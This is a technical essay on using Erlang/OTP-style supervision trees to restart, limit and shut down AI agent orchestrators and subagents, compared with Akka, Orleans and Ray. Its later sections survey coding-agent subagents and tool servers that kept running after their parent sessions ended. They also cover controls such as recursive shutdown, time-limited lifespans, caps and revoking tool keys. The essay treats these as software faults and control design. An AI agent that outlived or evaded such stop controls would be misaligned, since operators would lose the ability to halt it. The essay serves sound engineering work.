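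The case for separating the supervisor from the orchestrator is stronger for agents. A supervisor has to be free to react, and an orchestrator can spend two minutes waiting for its model. OTP's supervisor is blocked while it starts or stops a child, so Erlang/OTP programmers are advised to keep those phases short, and any model call is too long by that standard. The orchestrator is also among the parts most likely to fail, since its conversation grows with every subtask. If it runs as a sibling of the subagents, the supervisor still has the complete list of them after the orchestrator crashes and can stop every one, whereas that list would be lost if the orchestrator were their parent.

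*Chorex* (2025), an Elixir library for programs in which several processes follow one common script, separates the roles further. One extra process watches for crashed participants, restarts them and reconnects the others to them, while a second only cleans up. If either extra process crashes, the whole group ends.

### Strategies that do not match the real dependencies

Each of the three strategies applies a fixed rule to the supervisor's list of child processes, but the dependencies between processes change as the work proceeds. *Reliability and Fault-Tolerance by Choreographic Design* (2017) criticizes Erlang "folklore" for simply prescribing one-for-one or one-for-all, and calls for automated ways to check whether a recovery policy is correct.

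Suppose the accounting subagents passed work to each other directly. The invoice subagent sends forty invoices to the charging subagent, which charges ten customers and then crashes, losing the other thirty invoices in its message queue. If only the charging subagent restarts, it waits for invoices that the invoice subagent has already sent and will not send again. Neither process crashes, so the supervisor does nothing, and the remaining customers are not charged. If all the subagents restart, the invoice subagent sends all forty invoices again, including the ten that customers have already paid.

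Neykova and Yoshida (2017), in *Let It Recover*, compute the right set of processes from a description of the conversation. Their method uses *multiparty session types*, a notation in which the programmer writes down in advance who sends which message to whom, and in what order. Before the program runs, an algorithm turns this into a graph of which messages depend on which, and from the graph into a table. For each point at which a process can fail, the table lists the processes that must go back and the step to which each returns. Two rules do most of the work:

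- If the failed step depended on earlier messages, their original senders must send them again.
- Any message that might have been in the failed process's queue must also come again. A process that has not yet sent its message can ignore the request.

The paper's main example is a negotiation. Members of two teams pass a price along a chain to their team leader, both leaders send their offers to a trader, and the trader accepts one and rejects the other. If the third member of a team fails before passing the price on, only the first three members need to restart. If the trader fails after receiving one offer, every process has to restart, because the other offer may have been in the trader's lost message queue. If the trader fails after sending its last answer, no process needs to restart. No single OTP strategy handles all three cases correctly. With `one_for_all` above the trader and the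 teams, a trader failure after the last answer makes every process repeat a finished negotiation. With `one_for_one`, a trader that fails after receiving one offer restarts and waits forever.

OTP's `rest_for_one` strategy restarts the processes that started *after* the crashed one. Even in the easy case, then, it restarts the first three members of the chain only if the programmer starts the chain from its far end.

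Neykova and Yoshida prove that a system recovered by their table always continues from a state that it could also have reached without a failure. It cannot get stuck, leave messages unread or receive the wrong message next. They built the method into an Erlang supervisor and compared it with `one_for_all`, using about 100 processes for the ring and the shared calculation and about 200 for the negotiation and the web crawler:

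| Test | Where the failure was | Result against `one_for_all` |
|---|---|---|
| Ring of processes passing a message round and back | Next to the far end, so that two processes restart | 52% faster |
| Negotiation | At the trader, so that all restart | 7% slower |
| Web crawler, 100 runs | A random step, with a 20% chance of failing each time | Faster on average, most clearly after several failures |
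| Shared calculation | At the calculator, so that all restart | No gain |

The 52% comes from a failure placed where the method helps most, and the comparison excludes the other strategies because they left the conversation in an inconsistent state. Speed was not the main aim, though, and the 7% is a small drawback compared with the benefit of never having to guess the dependencies. In a further trial where many processes failed at once, the new method finished, but `one_for_all` quickly used up its permitted restarts and never did.

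Two of the method's assumptions are a problem for agents. It needs the whole conversation in advance, but an orchestrator's model often selects the next recipient during the job. It also assumes that processes have no state of their own, so repeating a message only takes extra time. Sending "charge customer 14" twice doesn't disrupt the conversation, but it can charge the customer twice. *Chorex* handles internal state during restarts by saving a checkpoint of the process's position in the program, local variables and unread messages, but the checkpoint doesn't cover external effects such as the payment.

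The accounts tree uses a cruder solution. Each subagent reads its input from the task record and writes its results there, so no important work exists only in a message queue. The subagents then depend on the record rather than on each other, and `rest_for_one` can express that dependency.

### When a supervisor gives up

A restart helps if the cause of the crash has gone away. Learn You Some Erlang compares a supervisor without a restart limit to somebody who keeps pressing a button on a remote control with no batteries. OTP calls its limit the restart intensity. If more than `MaxR` restarts occur within `MaxT` seconds, the supervisor stops all its children and then itself. The supervisor above it then follows its own rules, and may restart the whole group or stop as well.

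By default, an Erlang supervisor allows one restart in five seconds, so it shuts down if a second crash occurs within that time. Elixir's *Supervisor* allows three restarts in the same period, so it shuts down on the fourth crash.

Such numbers suit a process that fails within milliseconds of starting. Suppose a child fails every *d* seconds. The supervisor gives up at restart number `MaxR` + 1, and the time from the first restart to that one is `MaxR` × *d*. All of them must fall within the period, so the supervisor gives up only if

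```text
MaxT > MaxR × d   (approximately)
```

With the defaults, *d* must be less than about five seconds. Suppose an orchestrator works for ten minutes, then crashes on an invoice file too large for its model's context window. Its replacement crashes on the same file ten minutes later. The supervisor restarts the orchestrator about 144 times a day and never gives up. If each attempt costs $2 in model calls, this costs $288 a day, and the accounts never close. The accounts tree above has this fault because its code leaves out both numbers.

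To stop after three restarts, `MaxT` would have to be more than half an hour, which is longer than usually advised. The Erlang/OTP manual warns against combining five restarts with a period of an hour, because a burst of crashes and a single crash nearly an hour later are probably separate incidents. It recommends five or ten minutes instead. But with five restarts in ten minutes, the supervisor gives up only on a child that fails more often than every two minutes. The manual's advice is meant for bursts of crashes and logs that fill up. An agent's attempts are slow and expensive, so it seems better to multiply the number of attempts the company is willing to pay for by the longest time an attempt can take, and set the period slightly above the result.

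A long period causes trouble when many children share a supervisor, because the limit counts all their restarts together. If twenty subagents each fail every ten minutes on average, one of them crashes every thirty seconds. With a limit of three restarts in 31 minutes, the supervisor and all twenty subagents would shut down after about two minutes. Learn You Some Erlang describes a milder form of this problem in its process pools, where one pool that restarts too often can take down the others, and adds a layer so that each pool has its own supervisor. Agents that fail slowly also need a small supervisor each, with a long period and a low limit.

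The limit also misses some repeated attempts, because the death of a temporary child causes no restart. If the orchestrator responds to each crash of the charging subagent by requesting a new one, `subagent_sup` doesn't count these requests as restarts. The scaffolding must therefore count attempts per subtask in ordinary code and store the count in the task record, since a count in the orchestrator's memory resets to zero when the orchestrator restarts.

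### Limits on several levels

When a supervisor gives up and the one above restarts it, its restart count goes back to zero. The Erlang/OTP manual's rule of thumb is that the total number of restarts is the product of the restart limits of all the supervisors above the failing child. If two levels each allow ten restarts, the child restarts 100 times, which the manual calls "probably excessive".

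An exact count comes out higher. The lower supervisor starts the child once and restarts it ten times, and the eleventh crash ends the supervisor. That makes 11 starts. The upper supervisor also starts the lower one once and restarts it ten times, so the lower supervisor has 11 lives of 11 starts each:

```text
(10 + 1) × (10 + 1) = 121 starts
```

One of these is the original start, which leaves 120 restarts. For large limits the difference hardly matters, but for small ones it does:

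| Upper limit | Lower limit | Product rule | All starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 16 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 | 44 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 121 |

A programmer who keeps Erlang's default restart limit on two levels of supervisors and expects one retry of an expensive agent pays for three retries, or four starts in total. A third level with the same default doubles the number of starts to eight.

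These totals assume that each level's period is long enough to count repeated failures in the level below. If an orchestrator crashes every ten minutes and the lower supervisor allows three restarts in 31 minutes, the lower supervisor gives up at the fourth crash, after 40 minutes. The upper supervisor therefore sees a failure every 40 minutes (*d* = 40), and if its limit is also three restarts, its period must be longer than two hours. With a shorter period, it never exceeds its limit and restarts the lower supervisor forever.

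The multiplication applies to children on a supervisor's original list. When `subagent_sup` gives up because of a broken invoice subagent, `accounts_sup` restarts `subagent_sup` with no children. The broken subagent and its healthy siblings stay down unless the orchestrator requests them again.

When an application's top supervisor gives up, the application ends. If the application was started as permanent, in Erlang's sense, every other application and the runtime system shut down too. One unreadable invoice could then take down a company's web shop if the shop runs on the same node as the invoice processing.

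The accounts tree has the opposite problem, because escalation can stop there without an alarm. A supervisor that gives up exits with the reason `shutdown`, and according to the Elixir documentation, the level above then restarts it only if it is permanent. But a supervisor with automatic shutdown should *not* be permanent, according to the Erlang/OTP documentation, because it would start again as soon as its work was finished. If `accounts_sup` is a transient child, the supervisor above it does nothing, whether the accounts are closed or the orchestrator has crashed too often.

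To tell the two apart, the company can add a small process that monitors `accounts_sup`. When the process receives the `'DOWN'` message, it checks the copy of the task record saved on disk. If the orchestrator never marked the month as closed, the process sends the list of unpaid invoices to the bookkeeper. Sending the list is the simpler fallback task from Armstrong's original scheme, and OTP's supervisor has no setting for such a task.

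### Waiting before the next attempt

If the model provider is down for ten minutes, an agent that needs it at start-up will use up any reasonable number of immediate restarts. Programs usually handle this with *backoff*, which means waiting longer after each failure before trying again, for example one second, then two, then four. They often add *jitter*, a random variation in the wait, so that many clients that failed at the same moment do not all retry at once.

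OTP's supervisor has no backoff. It restarts a crashed child immediately and, if the start fails, tries again immediately until it reaches the restart limit, according to *EEP XXX* (Scott and Uhlig, 2021), a draft that never received a number. The current manual's list of settings doesn't include a delay either.

Users have asked for years for a way to make supervisors wait before restarting a child. Carlsson (2019), in *Supervisor restart backoff*, reported that his own patch was "in limbo" after a conflict with other changes. Nicolas Martyanoff later raised the problem again because his network connections failed, restarted at once, failed again and brought down the application. He argued that an immediate restart is almost never right, since neither a bug nor an outage goes away in a millisecond. Andin (2021), in *delayed child restart with incremental back-off*, replied that the OTP team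 saw merit in the idea but had no pressing use for it and could not change the default behaviour of existing programs.

Scott and Uhlig's draft would have given each child a fixed delay before restarting. Hebert (2021) firmly opposed this in *EEP proposal*, the mailing-list thread about the draft, arguing that under `one_for_all` the whole group would wait for its slowest member, even if the others could start at once. He also argued that a fixed delay would soon be too simple, because users would want growing delays, then jitter, then a *circuit breaker*, which stops all calls to a failing service until there are signs that it has recovered. Hebert wanted the worker to handle all of this, using the good libraries that already exist. Valim (2021), who created Elixir, agreed, and added that a worker can also collect requests while it waits for its connection. Hebert later compared the proposal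 to shipping a slow sorting method when everybody knows a better one. Scott (2021) eventually agreed to drop the proposal, but defended the people who ask for delays, arguing that their problem is simple, that waiting would solve it, and that the reasons for the refusal do not apply to them.

A delay before each restart lengthens *d* in the formula above, so a delay of `MaxT` divided by `MaxR` or more disables the restart limit. The draft includes this warning but prints the fraction upside down. With Erlang's defaults, a delay of five seconds is enough, and the supervisor would then keep restarting a child that always fails, without ever giving up.

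Programmers who want delays anyway can use a modified supervisor. brod includes a copy of OTP's supervisor with restart delays added. delayed_otp's *DelayedSup* can double the delay after each crash, starting at 200 milliseconds, and reset it once the child has run for more than five seconds. An agent that crashes every ten minutes would reset the delay each time, so the delay would never grow, and the default restart limit doesn't catch such slow failures either. Symphony and Wactorz also add their own delays between attempts.

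For agents, Hebert's position has an advantage that did not come up in the thread. An agent process keeps its conversation if it catches the provider's error and waits, but loses it if it crashes and restarts after a delay. The agent should therefore start successfully even when the provider is down, tell the orchestrator that it is not ready, and retry with growing delays and jitter. All the company's agents probably use the same provider, so without jitter they would call it again in the same second.

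## How a tree is stopped, and how a child can outlive its supervisor

A supervisor stops its children when it exceeds its restart limit, when a significant child finishes, or when a crash under `rest_for_one` or `one_for_all` affects siblings. It follows the same procedure each time, which works well for processes inside the Erlang runtime. But AI agents often run as separate programs or start jobs on other companies' machines, where Erlang's signals have no effect.

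### The order and the waiting times

A supervisor that shuts down ends its children in the reverse of the order in which it started them. Erlang/OTP's design guide sets out the steps for each child:

1. The supervisor sends the child an exit signal with the reason `shutdown`.
2. It waits for the child to end. By default it waits up to 5 seconds for a worker and without limit for another supervisor.
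3. If the time runs out, it sends an explicit `kill`, which no process can trap.

The `shutdown` setting in the child specification changes the waiting time. The value `brutal_kill` skips straight to the `kill`.

A child that does not trap exits ends at the first signal, before it can clean up. According to Elixir's documentation, a process that needs to clean up must trap exits, and its supervisor must wait long enough for it to finish.

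In the accounts tree, `accounts_sup` first stops `subagent_sup`, which stops the subagents before it ends. `accounts_sup` then stops the orchestrator and, last, the task record, so a charging subagent can still write its final result to the record while it shuts down.

An ordinary supervisor stops its children one at a time, so the waiting times add up. Twenty subagents that may each take 30 seconds to stop could take ten minutes in total. A `simple_one_for_one` supervisor signals all its children at once and they clean up in parallel, so the same twenty would take about 30 seconds. They stop in no particular order, which doesn't matter for identical subagents. A supervisor is blocked while it stops a child, so it cannot restart its other children while it waits for a slow group below it to shut down.

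### Five seconds and a two-minute call

Five seconds is enough for a server to close a file, but an agent can wait minutes for a test run or for its model. Suppose the charging subagent is a `gen_server` that traps exits and calls its model directly, and the model takes two minutes to answer. The `shutdown` signal becomes a message in the subagent's queue, and the subagent can't read it until the model answers. The supervisor kills the subagent after five seconds, before its clean-up function can run, so trapping exits only delays the kill.

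A waiting time of more than two minutes would solve this, but it would also make some shutdowns very slow. It is better to make the model call in a separate process, so that the subagent can read the `shutdown` message immediately and abandon the call. A payment is different, because the subagent should find out whether it went through. If the payment service normally answers within 20 seconds, a waiting time of 30 seconds covers the charge in progress:

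```erlang
#{id => charging,
  start => {charging_subagent, start_link, []},
  restart => temporary,
  shutdown => 30000}
```

The subagent must also handle each customer as a separate message. If it works through the whole list in one step, it won't read the `shutdown` message until it has charged everybody.

### Waiting without a limit

A programmer can set a worker's waiting time to `infinity` so that the supervisor never cuts off its clean-up. The Erlang/OTP documentation warns that the clean-up must then always return, and the Elixir documentation discourages the setting. Suppose the charging subagent's clean-up function asks the payment service about the last charge and retries until it gets an answer. While the service is down, the subagent cannot exit. `subagent_sup` waits for the subagent, `accounts_sup` waits for `subagent_sup`, and the application cannot stop. The operator may have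 to kill the whole operating-system process, which also interrupts every other agent's clean-up.

A shutdown limit of `infinity` is safe for a supervisor as long as every worker below it has a finite limit, because the supervisor's shutdown then takes no longer than the sum of those limits.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a related fault. It took five seconds to exit if a subagent was present when the user closed it. The patch *fix: tui freeze when sub-agents are present* traces the delay to a server component and its listeners, each waiting for the other to finish. Presumably one of the waits had a time limit, since Codex did eventually exit.

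### Survivors inside the runtime

An unlimited wait for supervisors also prevents orphans. Suppose a programmer gives `subagent_sup` only five seconds to shut down, but the charging subagent below it needs thirty. `accounts_sup` then kills `subagent_sup` while it is still stopping its children. According to the Erlang/OTP documentation, a supervisor killed at this point may already have unlinked its children without having ended them. An unlinked child gets no exit signal when its supervisor dies, and the process that would have sent it the final `kill` is gone. If the charging subagent is stuck in a loop, it keeps running until somebody finds it.

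An orderly stop ends even a process that traps exits and ignores the exit message, because the supervisor then sends `kill`. If the supervisor dies suddenly, for example because an operator kills it directly, such a process can keep running unless it is a `gen_server` or checks for its parent's exit itself.

Native code can outlast the Erlang process that called it. Once the process counts as dead, its supervisor may start a replacement. A subagent that runs a small local model could then have two copies competing for the processor. The runtime blocks some of the leftover code's actions, such as sending Erlang messages. According to Erlang/OTP's reference manual, a well-behaved native function checks whether its process has exited, and stops if it has. If the function doesn't check, the only way to stop it early is to end the entire operating-system process.

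### Programs started through a port

Many coding agents are command-line programs. An Erlang process starts such a program through a *port*, a channel for exchanging data with it. The operating system, not Erlang, runs the program. According to Elixir's *Port* documentation, if the virtual machine crashes, the program's input and output channels close but the program does not automatically end.

Hedeland (2016), in *How do you kill an OS process that was opened with open_port*, explains that the operating system closes all of a process's channels when that process ends for any reason, so an external program can rely on its input closing. He argues that the only arrangement that always works is for the external program to exit when this happens. Truog (2016) adds in the same thread that a busy program may take a long time to check whether its input has closed. Some programs never check, such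 as `sleep 60`, which keeps waiting after the virtual machine has died.

There are several ways to make sure that the program ends:

- Elixir's documentation provides a wrapper script that starts the program, watches the input and kills the program when the input closes. The program then can't receive anything through its input, which rules the script out for an agent that gets its instructions that way. The script also kills only the program it started, not any others that this program started in turn.
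- erlexec, an Erlang library, runs external programs through a helper program that cleans them up when the virtual machine exits.
- MuonTrap, an Elixir library, can put the program in a Linux control group, a set of operating-system processes that the system manages together. If the port closes or the program exits, MuonTrap kills everything in the group.

A control group seems the best fit for coding agents because they start many further programs, such as test runs and compilers.

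adamwight (2025), in *erts*, a draft patch to Erlang's runtime system, proposed ending external programs automatically when the virtual machine exits. The patch signals the program's whole process group, which normally includes the programs it has started, although a program can leave by forming a group of its own. An Erlang/OTP maintainer supported the idea but knew of users who start background programs through Erlang. He wasn't sure whether they would want those programs to die with the virtual machine, and thought the existing behaviour should stay for them.

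### Shared fate ends where the runtime ends

Linked processes can stop together only where the Erlang runtime can reach them. A link connects an Erlang process to another Erlang process or to a port, but not to the external program behind the port. Even between two Erlang nodes, a broken network connection can leave a process running after its supervisor has received a `noconnection` exit signal.

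The runtime cannot stop a job running at a cloud service. Suppose the invoice subagent sends 4,000 scanned invoices to a text-recognition service that will work on them overnight. If a supervisor stops the subagent, the process waiting for the results ends, but the service continues and charges for the work. Some code has to send the service a cancellation request. The subagent's clean-up function can send it, but that function doesn't run if the subagent is stopped with `kill`. The subagent should write the job's identifier to the task record as soon as it has one, so that another process can cancel the job.

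When an agent runs as a command-line program, an Erlang process stands in for it in the supervision tree. If the stand-in crashes, its replacement launches a second copy of the agent, and the first copy may still be running. With the invoice subagent, this wastes money on model calls. With the charging subagent, both copies may charge the same customers, although `subagent_sup` lists only one child. Each new stand-in should end any processes left from the previous agent before it launches another. It can do so if the task record holds the name of the agent's control group. The program's process number is less reliable because the operating system reuses these numbers.

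### Coding agents that left processes behind

In 2026 users reported leftover processes like these from several coding agents. *The Subagent Resource Leak Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) traces one case in Codex. Each subagent started its own tool servers, which are separate programs that let an agent use tools such as a web browser. When the subagent finished, Codex ended its shell processes but not its tool servers, which kept using memory. The fix added a shutdown function to the component that manages connections to the tool servers.

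In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whole subagents kept running after their parent session ended. According to SynapseAI's *Task tool subagent processes not terminated after parent session ends (Linux)*, which reproduces a bug report, this happened whether the session ended by a crash, a keyboard interrupt, a timeout or a normal exit. theQuert, in *cc-reaper*, a clean-up tool for Claude Code, reports that a leftover process often uses 200 to 400 megabytes of memory, and that the total exceeds seven gigabytes after a day of several sessions. Commenting on a patch that shjeong92 (2026) wrote for opencode, another coding agent, a user reported finding 68 copies still running, most of them from the end of January, after closing terminal windows without first exiting the agent.

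Commands that agents start can also outlive them. In *Agent shell commands survive after Cursor closes*, a user of the code editor Cursor found test runs still putting a heavy load on the processor after the editor had closed. In *All MCP server processes are orphaned after conversation ends*, a user of Google's Antigravity reports that tool servers piled up with every conversation until the computer ran out of memory. Another Antigravity user, in *Completed Agent terminal tasks remain Running and leave uncancellable high-CPU log processes*, had to end stuck processes through the operating system. This happened with three different models, two from Google and one from Anthropic, so the fault was probably in the software around the model. The program hosting the agent may also be at fault. In *Claude Code 2.1.29 failing to terminate spawned instances in Cursor Terminal*, Cursor's staff suspected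 their own terminal, because the problem did not seem to occur in the computer's normal one.

Most of these are reports from individual users, so they show that several products have had the fault but not how common it is. The damage they describe is mainly wasted memory and processor time. The same fault would be more serious in an agent that can charge payment cards.

Cleaning up afterwards involves guesswork, because an orphan can look the same as a process still in use. In *Codex Subagents spawn tons of MCP instances*, a user killed what seemed to be orphaned tool servers and got an error from a Codex session that was still running. *cc reaper* ends a session's whole process group if the session closes normally. For sessions that crash, a separate program looks for orphans every 30 seconds and kills them after a one-minute grace period. It also needs a list of tool servers to spare because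 several sessions share them. A supervisor avoids this guesswork because it started its processes and keeps a list of them.

Sometimes an agent is meant to outlive the program that started it. In Anthropic's *agent view*, a screen for managing several Claude Code sessions, the sessions keep running after the user closes the view and reappear when the user reopens it. This is safe as long as the user can still find and stop them.

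### Who can stop what

Suppose the bookkeeper notices wrong charges and asks an operator to stop the accounts. If the operator kills a permanent process directly, its supervisor starts a new one. The operator must instead call `supervisor:terminate_child(Sup, Id)`, which stops the child with the usual signal and waiting time and leaves it down. Calling `supervisor:delete_child` then removes the child's specification. But if the supervisor itself restarts, it starts every child on its original list, including those the operator deleted.

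The orchestrator in the accounts tree is transient and significant, so the outcome depends on how the operator stops it:

| What the operator does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Sends the orchestrator `kill` | `accounts_sup` counts a crash, stops the subagents and starts a new orchestrator |
| Sends the orchestrator `shutdown`, and it does not trap exits | This counts as a normal exit, so the whole group shuts down |
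| Asks `accounts_sup` to stop the orchestrator | The orchestrator stays down and `subagent_sup` keeps running |
| Asks the supervisor above to stop `accounts_sup` | The whole group stops in order |

To stop the whole group, the operator should ask the supervisor above `accounts_sup`, not ask `accounts_sup` to stop the orchestrator. Automatic shutdown applies only when a significant child ends by itself. If `accounts_sup` stopped the orchestrator, the charging subagent would keep running unless its own code monitors the orchestrator and stops when it ends.

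That request has to come from outside the group, because an orchestrator that made it and waited for the reply would cause a deadlock. If the orchestrator traps exits, the deadlock lasts until its waiting time runs out, or forever if that time is `infinity`.

In Codex, a user can ask the main agent to stop a running subagent, according to OpenAI's documentation. This is convenient, but the main agent may be busy or misinterpret the request. Agents that move money should also have a stop command that ordinary code carries out.

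### Recursive shutdown, time limits and caps

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe subagents that continue "invisibly and ungoverned" after the agent that launched them has ended. They propose three controls:

- **Recursive shutdown:** when an orchestrator shuts down, it signals its subagents to shut down too.
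- **Time-limited lifespans:** an agent shuts down automatically after a set time, even if it is an orphan.
- **Caps:** the platform limits how many subagents run at once, how often they call outside services and how many resources they use.

An OTP supervisor already does recursive shutdown, but Reid and colleagues assign that job to the orchestrator. An orchestrator that crashes can't signal its subagents, and one that is waiting for its model may signal them late, so it is safer to leave the job to a separate supervisor.

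Recursive shutdown and time limits deal with different survivors:

| What is still running | Recursive shutdown | Time-limited lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| A child whose supervisor died while stopping it | Fails, because the sender is dead | Works |
| A process that traps exits and ignores the message | Works if a `kill` follows | Works if the limit ends in a `kill` |
| Native code | Fails | Works only if it ends the whole operating-system process |
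| An external program | Works if the signal also reaches the programs it started | Works if the operating system enforces the limit |
| A process beyond a broken connection | Fails while the connection is down | Works if the process's own machine keeps the time |
| A job at a remote service | Works if some code sends a cancellation request | Works if the service enforces the limit |

Time limits cover more cases because they don't depend on a message from the parent. The agent shouldn't enforce its own limit, however, because an agent stuck in a loop may never check the time. A fixed limit also has to allow for the longest legitimate job. If the limit is an hour and the orchestrator dies after ten minutes, the subagent can continue for another fifty. A short limit that the parent keeps renewing reduces the time an orphan can run. If the limit is two minutes and the parent renews it every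 minute, an orphan has at most two minutes left. But a two-minute network fault also ends healthy subagents.

Caps don't stop children from outliving their supervisors in any of these ways, but they limit how many orphans can accumulate. The opencode user with 68 leftover copies would have noticed sooner if a cap had blocked the eleventh. OpenAI's *Subagents* lists a Codex setting, `agents.max_threads`, that limits how many agent threads can be open at once. It counts only agents, so it would not have limited the tool servers that Vaughan describes. A cap also does little about the charging subagent, because a single orphan can charge the wrong customers.

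Reid and colleagues also want human reviewers to have the authority to revoke an agent's access to its tools. Revocation works even on an orphan that nobody can find. If the company cancels the charging subagent's key to the payment service, the subagent can't make new charges, wherever it is running.

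## How Akka, Orleans, Ray and Ergo tie an actor to its parent

An Erlang process can start another without a link, so the end of one affects the other only if the programmer links them. Akka, a toolkit for Scala and Java, stops every child when its parent stops, while actors in Microsoft's Orleans have no parents. Ray, a Python framework for spreading work over many machines, ends an actor when its creator ends, unless the programmer opts out. Ergo, a framework for Go, follows Erlang closely but makes links one-way.

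### In Akka, no child outlives its parent

Every Akka actor belongs to the actor that created it, according to Akka's *Part 1: Actor Architecture*. The user guardian is at the top, and if it stops, the whole system shuts down. The same holds in Apache Pekko, Akka's open-source fork, where a child "can never outlive its parent" (*Actor lifecycle*). A stopping parent first waits for its children to end. No Akka actor may run under a parent that has terminated, according to a reply in the forum thread *In what order are actors stopped?*

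When an orchestrator finishes normally, the receipt subagent therefore stops too, whereas under a plain Erlang link the subagent could keep running without its parent. The guarantee covers only actors, so an external program that an actor launched can keep running after the actor stops.

Akka's `stop` method takes effect only after the child finishes its current message. An actor stuck in a loop therefore never stops, and presumably holds up its parent too, whereas Erlang's `kill` can end a process in the middle of a loop.

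### Resume, restart, stop and escalate

Akka has an original "classic" interface and a newer "typed" one, in which the compiler checks which messages an actor accepts. In the classic interface, an actor that fails suspends itself and its children and notifies its parent. The parent has four choices, according to Apache Pekko's *Classic Supervision*:

- **Resume:** the actor keeps its state and carries on.
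- **Restart:** a fresh instance replaces the actor, without its state.
- **Stop:** the actor ends permanently.
- **Escalate:** the parent itself fails, and its own parent has to decide.

OTP has no equivalent of resume, because its supervisors deal only with processes that have already ended. An agent that resumed would keep its conversation, which is useful when the conversation took a lot of work to build up. But a failure can come from the message, an outside resource or damaged state inside the actor. Apache Pekko's *Supervision and Monitoring* recommends a restart unless the programmer can specifically recognise the failure, because damaged state can't otherwise be ruled out. An outage at the model provider is easy to recognise, so resuming after one seems reasonable.

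Programmers can also choose a different response for each type of error, which OTP supervisors don't support. For example, an agent could restart after a broken connection but stop when a file is too large for its model's context window.

In the classic interface, the parent both hands out the work and supervises it, so an orchestrator would supervise its own subagents. Kuhn, who used to lead the Akka team, criticises this arrangement in *Typed supervision* (2019) because a failed actor has to wait for its parent's decision while messages pile up. A busy parent therefore slows its children down. An orchestrator in the middle of a two-minute model call could leave a failed subagent suspended for most of that time. The parent also learns the details of every failure, and if its own behaviour comes to depend on them, failures can cascade.

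Akka's typed interface moves the decision about how to handle a child's failure into a wrapper around the child's code. Either the parent or the child's programmer can install the wrapper, which acts immediately without involving the parent. By default, the parent receives only a notice that the child has ended. Fixed library code still handles recovery, as in OTP, but there is no separate supervisor.

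The wrapper can also wait before a restart, which OTP's supervisor cannot do. *Akka Typed: Supervision* (Akka, 2017) gives an example in which the delay starts at 200 milliseconds and doubles up to a maximum of ten seconds, with up to 10% added at random. In that version of Akka, the actor lost any messages that arrived during the wait.

Typed Akka has no escalate option, but a parent can get a similar effect by *watching* a child, much as an Erlang process monitors another. Apache Pekko's *Fault Tolerance* explains that the parent receives a signal when the child ends, and fails too if it has no code to handle that signal. A failure can pass up the hierarchy this way, although only the immediate parent receives the original error. Typed Akka also omits the classic option of restarting all siblings together, which the Akka developers did not find useful.

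### A different default, without a stated reason

Classic actors restart by default after a failure. Typed actors stop unless the programmer chooses otherwise, according to Akka's *Learning Akka Typed from Classic* and Pekko's documentation. The 2017 announcement gives no reason for the change. Kuhn explains why the decision moved to the child, but not why stopping became the default. His closest remark is that actors are easier to understand if they only start and end, with no suspended state in between.

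For an agent that charges cards, stopping is the safer default, as it is in OTP. But an orchestrator that doesn't watch the charging subagent may wait indefinitely for a result from an actor that no longer exists.

### What survives an Akka restart

A restarted Akka actor keeps its address and its mailbox, the queue of messages waiting for it. The restart is invisible to other actors, and even those watching the actor receive no signal. Akka does not put the message that caused the failure back in the mailbox, so programmers who want a retry have to code it themselves.

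If the charging subagent fails on the eleventh of its forty invoices, an Erlang restart would lose the 29 still waiting. In Akka, the restarted subagent keeps them and skips only the eleventh. This is nearly right for payments, since the eleventh charge may already have gone through, but somebody has to find out whether it did. Before a restart, the actor receives a `PreRestart` signal and can record the doubtful charge. When it stops permanently, it receives `PostStop` instead, so the clean-up code must handle both signals.

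In Akka, a parent's children stop by default when it restarts, because its start-up code usually creates them and would otherwise create duplicates. The setting `withStopChildren(false)` keeps the existing children, provided the code that creates them is outside the part that restarts.

An orchestrator could use this setting to restart without interrupting its subagents. But if it had started them during the job, it would lose its notes on which subagent was doing what. According to the Akka documentation, an actor can list its children, but the list doesn't show what type of messages each one accepts. The restarted orchestrator would still need a task record stored outside its own memory.

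### Orleans: actors without parents

Microsoft's researchers built Orleans for cloud services, and it has run services for the Halo games since 2011. An Orleans actor, called a *grain*, always exists in a virtual sense, so a program cannot create or destroy it. When a message arrives for a grain that is not in memory, Orleans starts an instance on an available server, and it later removes idle instances. If a server crashes, Orleans starts a new instance of each lost grain on another server when the next message for that grain arrives. Microsoft argues that Erlang and Akka leave too much of this work to programmers, who must be distributed systems experts to get it right.

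An Orleans grain has no parent, so errors go to the caller. Microsoft's *Handling failures* explains that getting a reference to a grain always succeeds, but a call to it can fail. One benefit for agents is that if the charging subagent is a grain named `charging-march`, for example, a replacement orchestrator can reach it by that name without its predecessor's list of children.

However, an actor recovers only when it receives its next message. If a server crash takes down both the orchestrator and a subagent halfway through its list of accounts, the remaining accounts go unprocessed unless another program calls them. An OTP supervisor on another machine would receive exit signals and could restart its children without waiting for a call.

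Stopping a group of grains is also awkward, because Orleans has no supervision tree to shut down and a late message can reactivate a grain. To be certain that charging had stopped, an operator would have to revoke the grains' key to the payment service.

A grain loses its memory when its server fails, but its saved state can survive. The grain's code saves that state by calling `WriteStateAsync`, as an example in Microsoft's *Grain persistence* shows. Orleans reloads it before the new instance receives any messages, according to Microsoft's *Grain.OnActivateAsync Method*. Any changes made after the last save are lost. If the saved state makes the start-up code fail, every later call will probably fail too. Grains never enter a permanent failure state, so Orleans has no equivalent of an OTP supervisor that stops restarting a process and passes the failure to its own supervisor.

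By default, Orleans delivers each message at most once, and a caller that gets no reply in time receives a timeout error. Programmers can turn on automatic retries, but the same message may then arrive several times. Microsoft's *Messaging delivery guarantees* states that Orleans keeps no lasting record of which messages have arrived, because doing so would add considerable overhead. With retries on, a request to charge customer 14 could therefore reach the charging grain twice.

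### Ray: tied to the creator unless detached

A Ray actor runs in its own operating-system process, and its *owner* is the worker that created it. If the owner dies, the actor dies too, and Ray will not restart it even if the programmer has allowed restarts, according to Ray's *Actor fault tolerance*. A Python actor also ends when no program holds a reference to it, so an orchestrator that carelessly discards the last reference to a subagent ends the subagent. In this case, Ray lets the actor's tasks complete and then calls its clean-up method, if it has one. According to Ray's *Terminating actors*, this shutdown has a default limit of 30 seconds, after which Ray kills the actor.

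In Ray, a programmer can make an actor outlive its creator by setting its lifetime to `detached`. Ray will then still restart the actor after the creator has gone, up to the actor's restart limit. Ray's *Named Actors* explains that naming an actor does not detach it. Ray never cleans up a detached actor while the cluster is running, so other code must end it when the work is done.

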